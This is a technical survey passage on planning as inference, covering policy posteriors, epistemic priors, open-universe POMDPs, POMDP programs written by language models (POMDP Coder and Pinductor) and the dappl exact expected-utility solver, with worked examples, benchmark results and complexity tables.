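Levine's tutorial corrects for luck by holding the transition probabilities at their true values while the engine infers the actions. The resulting agent maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its choices. In the example, it picks the sure option 62% of the time, as softmax does.

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, removes the optimality variables altogether. His program treats the whole policy as the unknown and gives each policy π a probability

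$$p(\pi) \propto e^{J(\pi)}$$

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. The average over luck comes before the exponential, so the policy with the highest expected reward is always the most probable. To act, the agent draws an action with the probability that a policy from this distribution would choose it.

Tolpin compares the approaches in two small examples. In the first, each of two actions gives a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. His method and the entropy bonus produce the same choice probabilities, while optimality variables produce slightly different ones. If the actions have a 90% and a 10% chance of reward, his method and the entropy bonus choose the better action with probability 69.0%, and optimality variables choose it with probability 68.5%. The gap is small because optimality variables rank actions correctly when rewards can only be 0 or 1.

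The second example shows how Tolpin's method differs from the entropy bonus. One action ends the task with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the start, where it must choose again. Tolpin's agent chooses the rewarded action 73% of the time. The agent with the entropy bonus chooses it only 55% of the time, because returning to the start lets it collect the bonus again. Tolpin's agent gets no such benefit from returning, because each policy in Tolpin's distribution always makes the same choice in the same state.

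In the policy posterior, as in softmax choice, many poor options together can have more total probability than the best one. A 4-by-4 grid with four moves in each cell has about 4.3 billion policies. If one policy were the best and all the others were equally good, its expected reward would have to be about 22 higher than theirs to give it a 50% chance of being selected. Reaching the goal in Tolpin's grids earns only 5. Tolpin interprets the scale of the rewards as the strength of the agent's preferences.

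His experiments use a form of sequential Monte Carlo with ten weighted guesses, each representing a policy. All ten share the same random outcomes, so two policies that take the same action in the same state get the same result. Otherwise, some guesses would gain weight because they were lucky. In a slippery grid with a swamp beside the start, the agent mostly moved away from the swamp first when the guesses shared outcomes, but often took the short, risky path to the goal when each guess had its own. Sampling outcomes separately reintroduced the optimism that the definition of the posterior rules out.

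Tolpin also compared his method with Soft Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm that uses the entropy bonus. In blackjack, where the best policy loses 0.06 per game on average, his agent lost 0.19 and Soft Actor-Critic lost 0.32. Multiplying the rewards by 100 reduced his agent's loss to 0.12, and nearly removing the entropy bonus reduced Soft Actor-Critic's loss to 0.08.

In Triangle Tireworld, a driver must reach a goal without getting stranded by a flat tyre. Cutting all rewards to a fifth raised the success rate of Tolpin's agent from 47% to 57% on the easiest problem he reports, and from 29% to 44% on another. Smaller rewards should normally make the agent's choices less reliable, so the improvement suggests that the approximate inference engine was limiting performance, since it works poorly when the posterior is sharply concentrated. In a course-planning task, neither Tolpin's agent nor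 Soft Actor-Critic worked reliably beyond the three easiest problems. On the first of these, the worst 5% of runs had an average cost of 176 for Tolpin's agent and 97 for Soft Actor-Critic. Tolpin's formulation is better than one based on optimality variables, but his engine doesn't always solve it well.

### Adding a reward for information

An agent that doesn't know its environment also needs a reason to explore. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds a shortcoming in Levine's framing when the agent must learn to control an unknown system. Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, deals with exploration by giving information a value of its own. It scores each plan u by its expected free energy, which the agent tries to make small:

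$$G(u) = \text{risk} + \text{ambiguity} - \text{novelty}$$

Risk measures how far the distribution of states the agent expects is from the one it prefers. Ambiguity is the randomness of the observations it would get in those states, and novelty is how much it would learn from those observations about unknown features of the world.

Earlier planners of this kind needed special search procedures. Nuijten and colleagues prove that ordinary variational inference, which fits an approximate distribution by optimisation, can replace them. They add "epistemic priors", extra factors that make informative plans more probable, to the model. Inference then minimises the average expected free energy plus a penalty for departing from the model's predictions.

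One experiment compared three kinds of agent in a maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue that shows which arm. The agent with epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Agents using marginal inference or planning inference never visited the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time.

In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) then asked whether valuing information was enough. They adapted the knob problem so that the agent must visit a cue to learn which of two locations is the goal. An agent with epistemic priors achieved the best outcome in 98% of 100 episodes. When its planned actions could not depend on future states, it still visited the cue every time but succeeded in only 1% of episodes. An agent using planning inference without the priors never visited the cue and succeeded in 44%, roughly what guessing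 would give.

A planner that works with belief states, like the tiger agent, would not need the extra reward for information, because visiting the cue raises its expected reward from 0.33 (for taking the safe exit) to 1. The planners in this experiment don't represent what information they will have later. Their planned actions can depend on the true goal whether or not they have visited the cue, which probably explains why planning inference found no benefit in visiting it.

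Epistemic priors can fill this gap, but they also change the agent's objective by rewarding novelty even when the information can't improve any later decision. In a grid puzzle with a key and a locked door, agents with and without the priors both succeeded in 89% of episodes, but agents with the priors took about 31 steps on average, compared with 27 for agents without them.

The risk term can also favour gambling when there is nothing to learn. If the preferred distribution is proportional to exponentiated reward, a plan's score is its expected reward plus the entropy of its outcomes. The even gamble between 5 and 0 then scores 2.5 + 0.69 = 3.19, while the certain reward of 3 scores 3.

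Epistemic priors also make it harder to be sure that the inference engine is correct. They depend on the distribution the engine computes, so the program no longer fixes the correct answer before inference starts. A proof that an engine returns the posterior of a fixed program would therefore not cover this case, although Nuijten and colleagues report that the optimisation converged reliably in their tests.

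### What a correct engine would guarantee

The choice between a sure 3 and an even chance of 5 or 0 shows how much depends on the question. All the answers below are exact:

| What the program asks for | Choice | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, given success | Gamble, 79% of the time | The agent counts on luck |
| The most probable trajectory (MAP) | Gamble | It ignores every other outcome |
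| The best fixed sequence, with λ = 1 | Gamble | It seeks risk and can't plan to react |
| The best policy, with λ = 1 | Gamble | It seeks risk |
| The best policy, as λ approaches 0 | Sure 3 | The model or the rewards may be wrong |
| A posterior over policies | Sure 3, 62% of the time | It still gambles 38% of the time |
| Lowest expected free energy | Gamble | It values varied outcomes and information for their own sake |

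A certificate of accurate inference could be valid in every row, but to support a claim about the agent's decisions, it would need a second proof that the program's answer is also the policy that maximizes expected utility. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues supply such a proof for the fifth row. For the other rows, the developer would have to show that the difference doesn't matter in the intended use, for example because outcomes are almost certain.

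Tests can miss the problem if they contain too little randomness. MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all recommend equally good plans when outcomes are certain, and four of the six competition domains were nearly deterministic. An agent could pass many such tests and still take the gamble with a possible loss of 1,000.

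## POMDPs written as programs, by people and by language models

Even with the right inference query, a planner can choose badly if its program misdescribes the world. Writing a POMDP as a program means specifying how the world starts out, how actions change it, what the agent will observe and what earns a reward. People usually write these programs by hand. Since 2025, researchers have also had language models write them, and the programs are then tested against recorded data.

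### Objects the programmer could not name

The program for the tiger problem lists everything that exists: two doors and a tiger. A household robot can't start from such a list because it doesn't know what is in the cupboards. *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (2018) calls settings like this, where the agent doesn't know in advance which objects the world contains, "open domains". Open-universe languages such as BLOG can describe them. *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) extends a language of this kind to decisions.

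Decisions raise a problem that doesn't come up when a program only makes inferences. Suppose a key is under one of ten identical mugs. Lifting a mug costs 1, and taking the key earns 5. A careless program might look like this:

```
key_mug = uniform_draw(mugs)
actions: lift(m) for any mug m; take_key
```

The expression `key_mug` refers to a mug, so the planner can treat `lift(key_mug)` as a valid action. The resulting plan needs only one lift and has a predicted payoff of 4. The probabilities, utilities and inference are all correct, but a real robot can't carry out this plan because it has no motor command for lifting "the mug with the key under it". It would have to lift the mugs one at a time, 5.5 of them on average, for an average payoff of -0.5, so it should leave the mugs alone.

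The program does not distinguish between knowing that the key is under some mug and knowing which mug it is under. The robot's belief assigns probability 1 to the key being under a mug, but only 0.1 to any particular mug.

Observations can be misspecified in a similar way. If the program reports whether m is dirty for every mug m, the agent learns how many mugs there are, including those in closed cupboards, and whether two sightings were of the same mug, neither of which a camera provides.

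*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) states that the effects of an action can depend on anything in the current state, but the choice of action can depend only on what the agent observes and remembers. So if two possible worlds have produced the same observations, the agent must send the same motor command in both. The action `lift(key_mug)` breaks this rule because it would move the arm to a different place in each world.

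A program can follow the rule by naming what the sensors report. The camera might produce numbered detections, each caused by some object or by a false alarm, and an action could be "reach for whatever caused detection 7". This lets the robot pick up a mug that had no name when the programmer wrote the program.

Srivastava and colleagues give semantic definitions that produce POMDPs provably consistent with the agent's sensors and actuators. Their framework handles cases such as seeing a new object and picking it up, which earlier methods could neither represent nor solve. This consistency rules out plans like `lift(key_mug)`, regardless of the probabilities in the program. The proof doesn't guarantee that the programmer described the sensors and actuators correctly, so the robot can still drop the mug if the program overstates the gripper's strength.

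### Planning with a few chosen beliefs

To solve these problems, Srivastava and colleagues use a variant of point-based value iteration, an approximate algorithm that Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, in *Point-based value iteration*, developed for ordinary POMDPs. It relies on the fact that the value of a fixed plan is a weighted average of its values in the different states. If α(s) is a plan's value when the true state is s, the best available plan at belief b is worth

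$$V(b) = \max_{\alpha} \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s)$$

In the tiger problem, opening the right door is worth 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right. Exact methods keep every plan that is best for some belief. Pineau and colleagues instead choose a small set of representative beliefs by simulating random runs and keep one plan for each. To extend the plans by one step, the algorithm tries every action at each belief. For each observation that could follow, it picks the stored plan with the highest value at the updated belief.

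A poorly chosen set of beliefs can make the agent miss opportunities. If the set contains only a 50% and a 97% belief that the tiger is on the left, the algorithm never stores a plan that opens the left-hand door, so an agent that has heard two roars from the right would keep listening. But if the algorithm computes the values of its stored plans exactly, none of those values exceeds the best achievable under the model, because the agent could actually follow each plan.

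An open-universe model can have infinitely many possible worlds, so the algorithm can't store a separate value for each one. A planner can instead estimate a plan's value by simulating it in sampled worlds, but a lucky sample can make a plan look better than it is. Inference is also slow. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, Braz and colleagues, 2012) describes the general-purpose methods of the time as far less efficient than those for more restricted languages. To narrow the gap, the paper generalises Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain method that redraws one variable at a time, and proves the generalised version correct.

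Other planners simplify the problem to reduce the work. *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order POMDPs* (Sanner and Kersting) uses logical statements about all or some objects to handle many states, actions and observations at once. *Model-Based Relational RL When Object Existence is Partially Observable* (Vien and Toussaint, 2014) has the agent learn rules for updating its beliefs, and proves that the rules approximate the exact update. In *Seeing is Believing* (2025), a statement such as "the cup is empty" can be true, false or unknown, and the planner reasons about objects that it only conjectures to exist. An auditor would have to check both the program and whether these simplifications suit the task.

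### A language model as programmer

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the POMDP as a program. The system, POMDP Coder, starts with an English description of the task, ten human demonstrations, and code that defines the possible states, actions and observations. The demonstrations don't need to be good, because the system uses them to learn how the world works rather than to copy the actions. They must include the hidden states, so the method requires that these states be observable once an episode is over.

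The procedure has five steps:

1. The language model sees a few recorded examples and writes short programs in Pyro for the starting states, transitions, observations and rewards.
2. The system runs each program repeatedly in the recorded situations and looks for recorded outcomes that the program never produces.
3. It shows the language model some of these failures, alongside what the program produced in the same situations, and asks for a repair.
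4. It keeps every version and chooses which to repair next partly at random, favouring versions with few failures. It stops when no failures remain or after 25 repairs.
5. A planner uses the best versions to act. After each episode, the system adds the new data to the demonstrations and repairs the programs again if necessary.

The score in step 4 is called coverage, the share of recorded outcomes y that the program considers possible in their situations x:

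$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y_i \mid x_i) > 0\big]$$

Curtis and colleagues also tried scores that compare whole distributions, but found that these led to more overfitting and were harder for the language model to interpret.

The planner looks for the lowest-cost path through possible future beliefs. The cost of a path falls with expected reward and rises by −0.1 log p for each observation of probability p along it. This penalty is so small that the planner can overvalue paths that depend on unlikely observations. In the example with the mugs, finding the key on the first lift has a probability of 0.1, which adds only 0.23 to the cost. If the planner samples that outcome, it values the search at about 3.8, although searching loses 0.5 on average. Replanning after each observation corrects the robot's beliefs, but by then the robot has already made the mistake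 of starting the search. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that their planner isn't optimal and note that another could replace it.

POMDP Coder was tested on the tiger problem, on a classic problem about sampling rocks, and on five tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of the grid. In the Lava task, for example, the agent has to find a gap in a column of lava, and in Unlock it has to find a key and open a door. Each method had five training runs with ten episodes each. POMDP Coder matched or outperformed a table of transition counts, a policy copied from the demonstrations, and a language model that chose each action directly. The language model often got stuck in loops and failed to learn that obstacles block movement, even though the demonstrations included collisions.

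The demonstrations and the agent's own experience were both useful. Without its own experience, the agent could walk into lava because the demonstrations hadn't shown that lava is deadly. Without demonstrations, it might never use the key in Unlock and so never learn what the key does.

After training on the demonstrations, the transition programs covered all the data in every task, including data that the language model hadn't seen. But in Unlock, the programs for the starting state covered 88% of the training examples and only 24% of the test examples on average. The test figures aren't fully independent, because the system uses training and test data together when it picks the best version.

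A Boston Dynamics Spot robot then used the method to look for an apple. In a small room, the apple was always on one of three cabinets, and in a large lobby it was always on one of five round tables. The language model inferred from ten demonstrations that the apple is always on a certain type of furniture. Curtis and colleagues report that this made the search more efficient than starting from the belief that the apple could be anywhere. Even with that broader belief, the robot succeeded in all ten runs in the small room and in eight of ten in the lobby. The narrower belief would fail if someone left the apple on a chair, because a program that gives chairs a probability of zero will never lead the robot to look there.

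### Learning without seeing the hidden state

Outside a simulator, it is often hard to find out the hidden states even after an episode. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, remove this requirement. Their system, Pinductor, judges a candidate program by how well it explains the recorded observations. It uses sequential Monte Carlo to track guesses about the hidden state, and gives more weight to guesses whose predicted observations are close to the real ones. The program's score is

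$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau \in D}\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim Q_{t+1}}\big[\log O(o_{t+1} \mid s, a_t)\big]$$

where τ is a recorded run and Q is the set of guesses after reweighting. The language model sees the score, examples of bad predictions, and situations where its earlier programs disagree about what happens next.

Six and colleagues compared several methods, running Pinductor and POMDP Coder with the same language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus. The table shows how often each method succeeded. In Block, a stacking game, the agent sees only the stack in front of it and the block it is holding.

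| Method | Lava | Unlock | Four rooms | Block | MineSweeper (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, same planner | 90% | 100% | 80% | 97% | 60% |
| POMDP Coder (sees hidden states afterwards) | 90% | 70% | 60% | 100% | 67% |
| Pinductor | 83% | 53% | 80% | 60% | 67% |
| Language model choosing actions | 10% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 67% |
| Table of counts | 7% | 7% | 17% | 0% | 7% |
| DreamerV3, given the demonstrations | 39% | 87% | 91% | 75% | 20% |

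DreamerV3, which learns a neural network model of the world, was trained on 1,000 episodes, while Pinductor learned from three. Pinductor's figures come from 30 episodes per task, so small differences mean little. Its results improved with stronger language models.

A planner can perform poorly even with a correct model. On the harder versions of MineSweeper, the planner won at most 3% of games with the true model. In Four rooms, the language model's first attempt was exactly right in 40 of 49 cases, but these programs earned an average reward of 0.049 out of a possible 0.639. Six and colleagues attribute the gap to the belief update and the planner's limited search.

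### Comparing a program with the whole world

Block has only 105,840 reachable states and four actions, so Six and colleagues could compare the learned programs with the true environment in all 423,360 state-action combinations. The reward and observation programs were right every time. The faulty transition programs all made the same mistake. When the agent tries to move the gripper past the edge of the row, these programs put it at the other end instead of leaving it where it is.

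The demonstrations couldn't reveal this mistake because the gripper never pushed against the edge in any of their 780 steps, so both rules fit the data equally well. Eight of ten training runs ended the demonstration phase with the right rule, but this isn't evidence that they learned it from the data, since the language model may have been more likely to write it from the start. Three of these eight switched to the wrong rule after gaining their own experience, and only one had switched back by its last episode.

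The wrong rule affected one in six combinations of state and action, but agents with that rule won none of their episodes, while agents with an exactly correct program won 95%. Those with the wrong rule spent 38% of their actions on moves that changed nothing, compared with 6% for those with the correct program. Under the wrong rule, one move past the edge seems to achieve what actually takes two moves in the other direction, so the planner keeps choosing that move.

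In Lava, a mistake of the same kind did little harm. Half the training runs produced a program in which the agent can't enter the lava. In the real environment it can, and doing so ends the episode. These runs earned an average reward of 0.457, against 0.514 for runs with exact programs. An agent has no reason to step into lava under either rule, so the best action is the same in every state. The harm from a modelling error therefore depends on whether it makes a bad action look best, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't measure.

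### What data can show about a model

A test against data can prove a program wrong by showing that it gives a recorded outcome zero probability, although a test that relies on sampling may mistake a rare outcome for an impossible one. Programs that assume the agent can see through walls tend to fail such tests because the real observations contradict them.

Passing is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on the score. In the tiger problem, coverage is perfect for any hearing accuracy strictly between 0 and 100%, so a program with an accuracy of 99.5% passes, although the true figure is 85%. An agent that relies on this program opens a door after a single roar, for a true average payoff of −6.5. Curtis and colleagues point out that coverage also indirectly rewards programs that allow too many outcomes. Pinductor's score has a similar weakness. It averages over guesses that the system has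 already reweighted to fit the observation, so spreading a program's guesses widely lowers its score only a little, as long as some of them match.

Ordinary likelihood, the probability a program gives to all the recorded data, does test the program's numbers. If the true accuracy is 85%, about eight roars typically give odds of twenty to one against a program that sets it to 99.5%. Reaching the same odds against a program that sets it to 80% takes about 360 roars. Large errors in the probabilities of frequent events are easy to detect, but detecting small errors, or errors about rare events, takes far more data than ten demonstrations provide.

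A record without accidents also can't rule out rare ones. If the 780 steps were independent and included no accident of a given kind, its probability could still be as high as 0.38% per step at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent would have a 98% chance of at least one such accident in 1,000 steps. This calculation also assumes that the agent will encounter the same situations as the demonstrators. But a planner acts differently from a person, and the Block agents failed because their plans included a move that nobody had demonstrated.

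For situations missing from the data, the program's rules come from the language model's prior knowledge. Repeating the request doesn't settle which rule is right. When Six and colleagues sent the same request for a Block program 50 times, 36% of the answers were exactly correct. The model's prior knowledge can also include the test itself. Even after they had replaced the meaningful names in the tasks, the model mentioned the MiniGrid benchmark in 48 of 50 Pinductor runs. Success on a familiar benchmark may therefore overstate how well the method would do in a building or game that the model has never encountered.

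When a system that learns from images makes a wrong prediction, the error may be in its model of the action or in its reading of the image, so both need checking. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) separates uncertainty about what actions do from uncertainty about which state an image shows.

Readable programs make it easier to find the gaps. An auditor can take two candidates that fit the data equally well and search for situations where they disagree, without knowing which is right. For Block, this search would find the edge of the row, and pushing the gripper against it once would show which candidate is right. But the method can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. POMDP Coder and Pinductor both rely on people to define which features a state can have. If the definition doesn't include a second apple or a person walking through the room,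 every candidate program will leave them out.

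## dappl: exact optimisation with a proved compiler

A correct program is of little use to an agent whose planner can't solve it. In Six and colleagues' Four rooms task, agents with exactly correct programs earned less than a tenth of the possible reward. *Scaling Optimization over Uncertainty via Compilation* (Cho, Gouwar and Holtzen, 2025) presents dappl, a language that avoids this problem for a restricted class of programs. Choices and rewards are part of the language, and if the solver finishes, it returns a policy with the maximum expected utility. Dappl extends the method behind Dice from inference to decisions.

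### The umbrella program

The paper's first example is about whether to carry an umbrella when there is a 10% chance of rain. With the options renamed, the program looks like this:

```
rainy <- flip 0.1;
choose [Take, Leave]
| Take  -> if rainy then reward 10 else reward -5
| Leave -> if rainy then reward -100 else ()
```

The keyword `choose` marks a decision, `reward` adds to the utility of the run, and `()` adds nothing. There are two policies:

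Take: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5

Leave: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10

The solver therefore returns "take", with an expected utility of −3.5. Adding `observe rainy` after the first line keeps only the runs with rain, so taking the umbrella is worth 10 and leaving it −100. Observing a dry day would reverse the decision, because taking the umbrella would be worth −5 and leaving it 0.

The position of a choice in the program determines what the agent knows when it makes the choice. If the programmer wrote a separate `choose` in each branch of `if rainy`, the policy could take the umbrella only on rainy days, for an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Both programs are valid in dappl, so the compiler can't detect the mistake of writing the second one when the real agent has to decide before it sees the weather. This mistake resembles the one with `lift(key_mug)`.

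### Computing expected utility on a diagram

Evaluating every policy from scratch would repeat a lot of work, so dappl compiles the program once into a binary decision diagram, the kind of graph Dice uses. Each node tests one true-or-false variable and has one outgoing edge for each value. In the umbrella program, the variables record whether it rains, which option the agent takes and which reward it receives.

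Dice gives each variable a probability. In dappl, each variable has a pair (p, u), where p is a probability and u an expected utility. The pairs form an expectation semiring, a number system with its own addition and multiplication:

$$(p,u)\oplus(q,v)=(p+q,\;u+v)\qquad (p,u)\otimes(q,v)=(pq,\;pv+qu)$$

Addition combines alternative outcomes. Multiplication combines events in the same run, weighting the utility of each by the probability of the other. Rain has the pair (0.1, 0), and a reward of 10 has the pair (1, 10). For an agent that takes the umbrella, the calculation is:

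Rain: (0.1, 0) ⊗ (1, 10) = (0.1, 1)

No rain: (0.9, 0) ⊗ (1, −5) = (0.9, −4.5)

Total: (0.1, 1) ⊕ (0.9, −4.5) = (1, −3.5)

The second number in the total is the policy's expected utility. One bottom-up pass through the diagram computes it in time proportional to the diagram's size.

### Why the maximum must come last

It might seem that the same pass could also find the best policy by taking the larger value at each decision. But if the diagram tests for rain before it reaches the decision, a pass from the bottom up settles the decision first, separately for wet and dry days:

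0.1 × max(10, −100) + 0.9 × max(−5, 0) = 1

The correct calculation averages over the weather and then takes the maximum, which gives max(−3.5, −10) = −3.5. The value of 1 is correct for an agent that knows the weather in advance.

One solution is to put all the decisions at the top of the diagram, as Vincent Derkinderen and Luc De Raedt did in a 2020 method. Cho and colleagues call this method 2AMC, after a later generalisation, two-level algebraic model counting. However, this ordering can make the diagram much larger. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no decisions, each with its own coin, and earns a reward if the coin lands heads for at least one "yes". The diagram for this condition has 22 nodes if each decision is next to its coin, but 2,048 if all the decisions come first, because every combination of decisions that could matter later then needs a separate path.

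The dappl compiler can use any order. Its solver then uses the incorrect calculation as an upper bound, which is valid because

$$\max_x \sum_y f(x,y) \;\le\; \sum_y \max_x f(x,y)$$

Here x stands for the decisions and y for the chance events. An agent that sees the outcomes of those events before choosing can always do at least as well as one that doesn't.

### Discarding policies without evaluating them

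The solver uses branch and bound, a search method that fixes one decision at a time. After each decision, it computes an upper bound on the value of any policy that includes the decisions made so far. If the bound is no higher than the value of the best complete policy found, the solver discards all of those policies.

For example, we can add a second decision to the umbrella program, whether to walk or take the bus. The bus costs 2, and someone without an umbrella still gets fairly wet on the way to the stop.

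| Policy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it is dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella, walk | 10 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Take umbrella, bus | 8 | −7 | −5.5 |
| Leave umbrella, walk | −100 | 0 | −10 |
| Leave umbrella, bus | −60 | −2 | −7.8 |

Suppose the solver has found the first policy and now considers leaving the umbrella. To compute an upper bound, it takes the better way of travelling for each kind of weather, which gives 0.1 × (−60) + 0.9 × 0 = −6. This is below −3.5, so the solver discards both remaining policies without evaluating either. If 20 yes-or-no decisions were still open, one comparison like this would rule out about a million policies.

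Researchers had already used branch and bound for decision problems, as in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled, Hansen and Yuan, 2013). Cho and colleagues believe they are the first to combine it with compiled diagrams to maximise expected utility. Computing each bound takes polynomial time in the size of the diagram, but if the bounds never rule anything out, the solver still has to try every policy.

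### What the proofs cover

Cho and colleagues prove three theorems about dappl, which together cover both its inference and its choice of policy:

1. The upper bound for a partial policy is at least as high as the value of every complete policy that extends it.
2. Branch and bound finds the maximum, because it never discards the best policy unless it has found another that is equally good.
3. For every program that passes dappl's type checker, compiling it and running the search gives exactly the maximum expected utility that the language's semantics defines.

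All the proofs are by hand, in the paper's appendices. They cover the compilation rules and the search algorithm, but not the software that implements them. The Isabelle-generated compiler for density functions has stronger assurance in this respect.

The software and the algorithm in the proof calculate upper bounds differently for programs with observations. For these programs, dappl divides a policy's expected utility from the runs that pass the observations by the probability of passing. Suppose the utility from those runs is at most −1 and the probability is between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on decisions still open. The result could be as high as −1 / 0.5 = −2. Dividing by 0.2 gives −5, and a solver that used −5 as its upper bound could discard the best policy. The algorithm in the proof calculates both quotients and takes the larger. According to an appendix, the implementation divides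 only by the smaller probability, which is valid if no utility is negative. A programmer can meet this condition by adding a large enough constant to the utility of every outcome. In the umbrella program, adding 100 to all four utilities doesn't change the best policy.

The division also lets a policy score well by excluding bad runs from the average, as in Gürtler and Kaminski's example. Suppose a programmer wants the person to stay dry and adds staying dry to the umbrella program as an observation. If the person leaves the umbrella, only days without rain satisfy the observation, so leaving it scores 0, while taking it still scores −3.5. The solver correctly returns "leave" for this program, but an agent that follows it gets −10 on average. Conditioning is safe here only if the agent's choices don't change the probability of the observation.

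dappl's semantics counts a run's rewards toward the expected utility only if the run returns "true".

### Why choosing is harder than inferring

Exact inference may have to add up exponentially many outcomes. Finding the best policy may require such a sum for each of exponentially many policies. Complexity theory describes how the difficulty increases:

| Task | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
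| Finding the best policy for an MDP | P-complete | An algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, but probably can't be sped up much by parallel computing |
| Exact inference | #P-hard | It is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula |
| Maximum expected utility | $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$-hard | It is at least as hard as searching exponentially many candidates when checking each one is itself a counting problem |
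| Planning in a POMDP for a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | It is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| Planning in a POMDP without a limit on steps | Undecidable in general | No algorithm can answer every case |

In $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$, NP stands for problems where a proposed solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. PP stands for questions about majorities, such as whether most assignments of "true" and "false" satisfy a formula. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, give a problem that combines the two. The problem is to decide whether the first few variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the others make it true. In a decision-making problem, the agent sets the first variables and chance sets the others.

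Inference is fast when the graph of dependencies between variables is close to a tree and each variable has few possible values. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) proves that finding the best strategy is still NP-hard in these cases. It also proves that an algorithm can get as close to the best value as the user likes, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

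The results for MDPs and for POMDPs with a limited number of steps come from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987). The paper also shows that, even after unlimited computation beforehand, an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal POMDP policy with only polynomial time and memory while it acts.

POMDPs are harder because a policy can be far longer than the description of the problem. A dappl program for the tiger problem with a separate `choose` for every sequence of roars would need 15 choices for four steps and more than a million for 20. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that planning for a limited number of steps is $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$-complete instead of PSPACE-complete if the policy has to be small. A dappl policy has one entry for each choice in the program with its loops written out, so its length is similarly limited.

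Without a limit on steps, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a given expected reward. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) uses this result to prove that choosing what an agent should be able to observe is also undecidable. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), the original result holds for both discounted and average reward. For average reward, no algorithm can even approximate the best value for every POMDP. The problem becomes NP-complete if only stationary policies are allowed, which always respond to the same observation in the same way. But with a stationary policy, the tiger agent would respond identically to every roar from the left, however many it had heard.

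### Benchmarks

Cho and colleagues compared dappl with two other exact solvers, ProbLog 2 and 2AMC. ProbLog 2, whose decision-making features go back to a 2010 extension of the logic language ProbLog, evaluates every policy. 2AMC puts the decisions first. Each solver had five minutes per problem.

The first three problems in the table come from small published Bayesian networks. Cho and colleagues turned some of the networks' variables into decisions and added random rewards. In the other problems, a robot that sometimes slips has to reach a goal on a grid with traps and obstacles.

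| Problem | dappl | ProbLog 2 | 2AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia network | 1.4 ms | 29 ms | 87 ms |
| Earthquake network | 1.0 ms | 15 ms | 19 ms |
| Survey network | 8.3 ms | 319 ms | 16.5 s |
| 3 × 3 grid, 4 moves | 19 ms | 3.9 s | 183 ms |
| 4 × 4 grid, 4 moves | 24.5 s | Timed out | 82.8 s |
| 5 × 5 grid, 3 moves | 21.0 s | Timed out | 24.6 s |
| 5 × 5 grid, 4 moves | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |

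On the three networks, dappl was also the fastest when Cho and colleagues attached the rewards to newly added variables.

The grids show how slow an exact general-purpose method can be. Value iteration solves them in microseconds because it needs to store only one value per cell. WebPPL can do the same kind of calculation in milliseconds. Cho and colleagues expect dappl to be most useful for short decision problems with many interrelated variables, where an MDP would need a separate state for every combination of values.

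Other solvers sometimes did better. 2AMC was especially fast in a test that allowed a single attempt to find a faulty router in a network. The decisions in this problem are almost separate from the rest of the program, so putting them first adds little work. Another test repeatedly flipped a coin and offered a choice of rewards after heads. The best policy is obviously to take the largest reward each time, but dappl was at most slightly faster than the other solvers. Cho and colleagues think this is because many policies had similar values, so the bounds ruled out few of them.

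### What programs can't contain

Every random variable and every choice in dappl must have a finite number of possible values, every loop must have a fixed maximum number of repetitions, and only one agent can make decisions. These limits ensure that the program compiles to a finite diagram, although the diagram may be too large to build.

The program about the lost pedestrian breaks two of these rules, because his distance from home is continuous and he walks until he arrives. To write it in dappl, a programmer would have to round the distances and limit the number of steps. The theorems would then guarantee the best policy for the simplified program, but someone would still have to show that this policy is good enough for the original problem.

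### Optimising in the middle of a program

Cho and colleagues built a second language, pineappl, on the same foundation. It supports marginal MAP inference, which finds the most probable values of some variables while averaging over the others. A program can then use those values in later steps. The compiler solves each marginal MAP problem on the part of the diagram it has already built, then continues from there. In a test with up to 140 of these problems in one program, running time grew roughly with the square of the number of problems. They prove by hand that the compiler is correct.

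The paper's example concerns a disease that half of all people have. It causes a headache in 70% of them, and 10% of people without the disease also have one. The program finds the most likely diagnosis for someone with a headache. The probability of disease is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) = 87.5%, so the diagnosis is positive. The paper gives 92% because of an error in the denominator, but this doesn't change the diagnosis. Complications affect 40% of the people who receive a positive diagnosis without having the disease.

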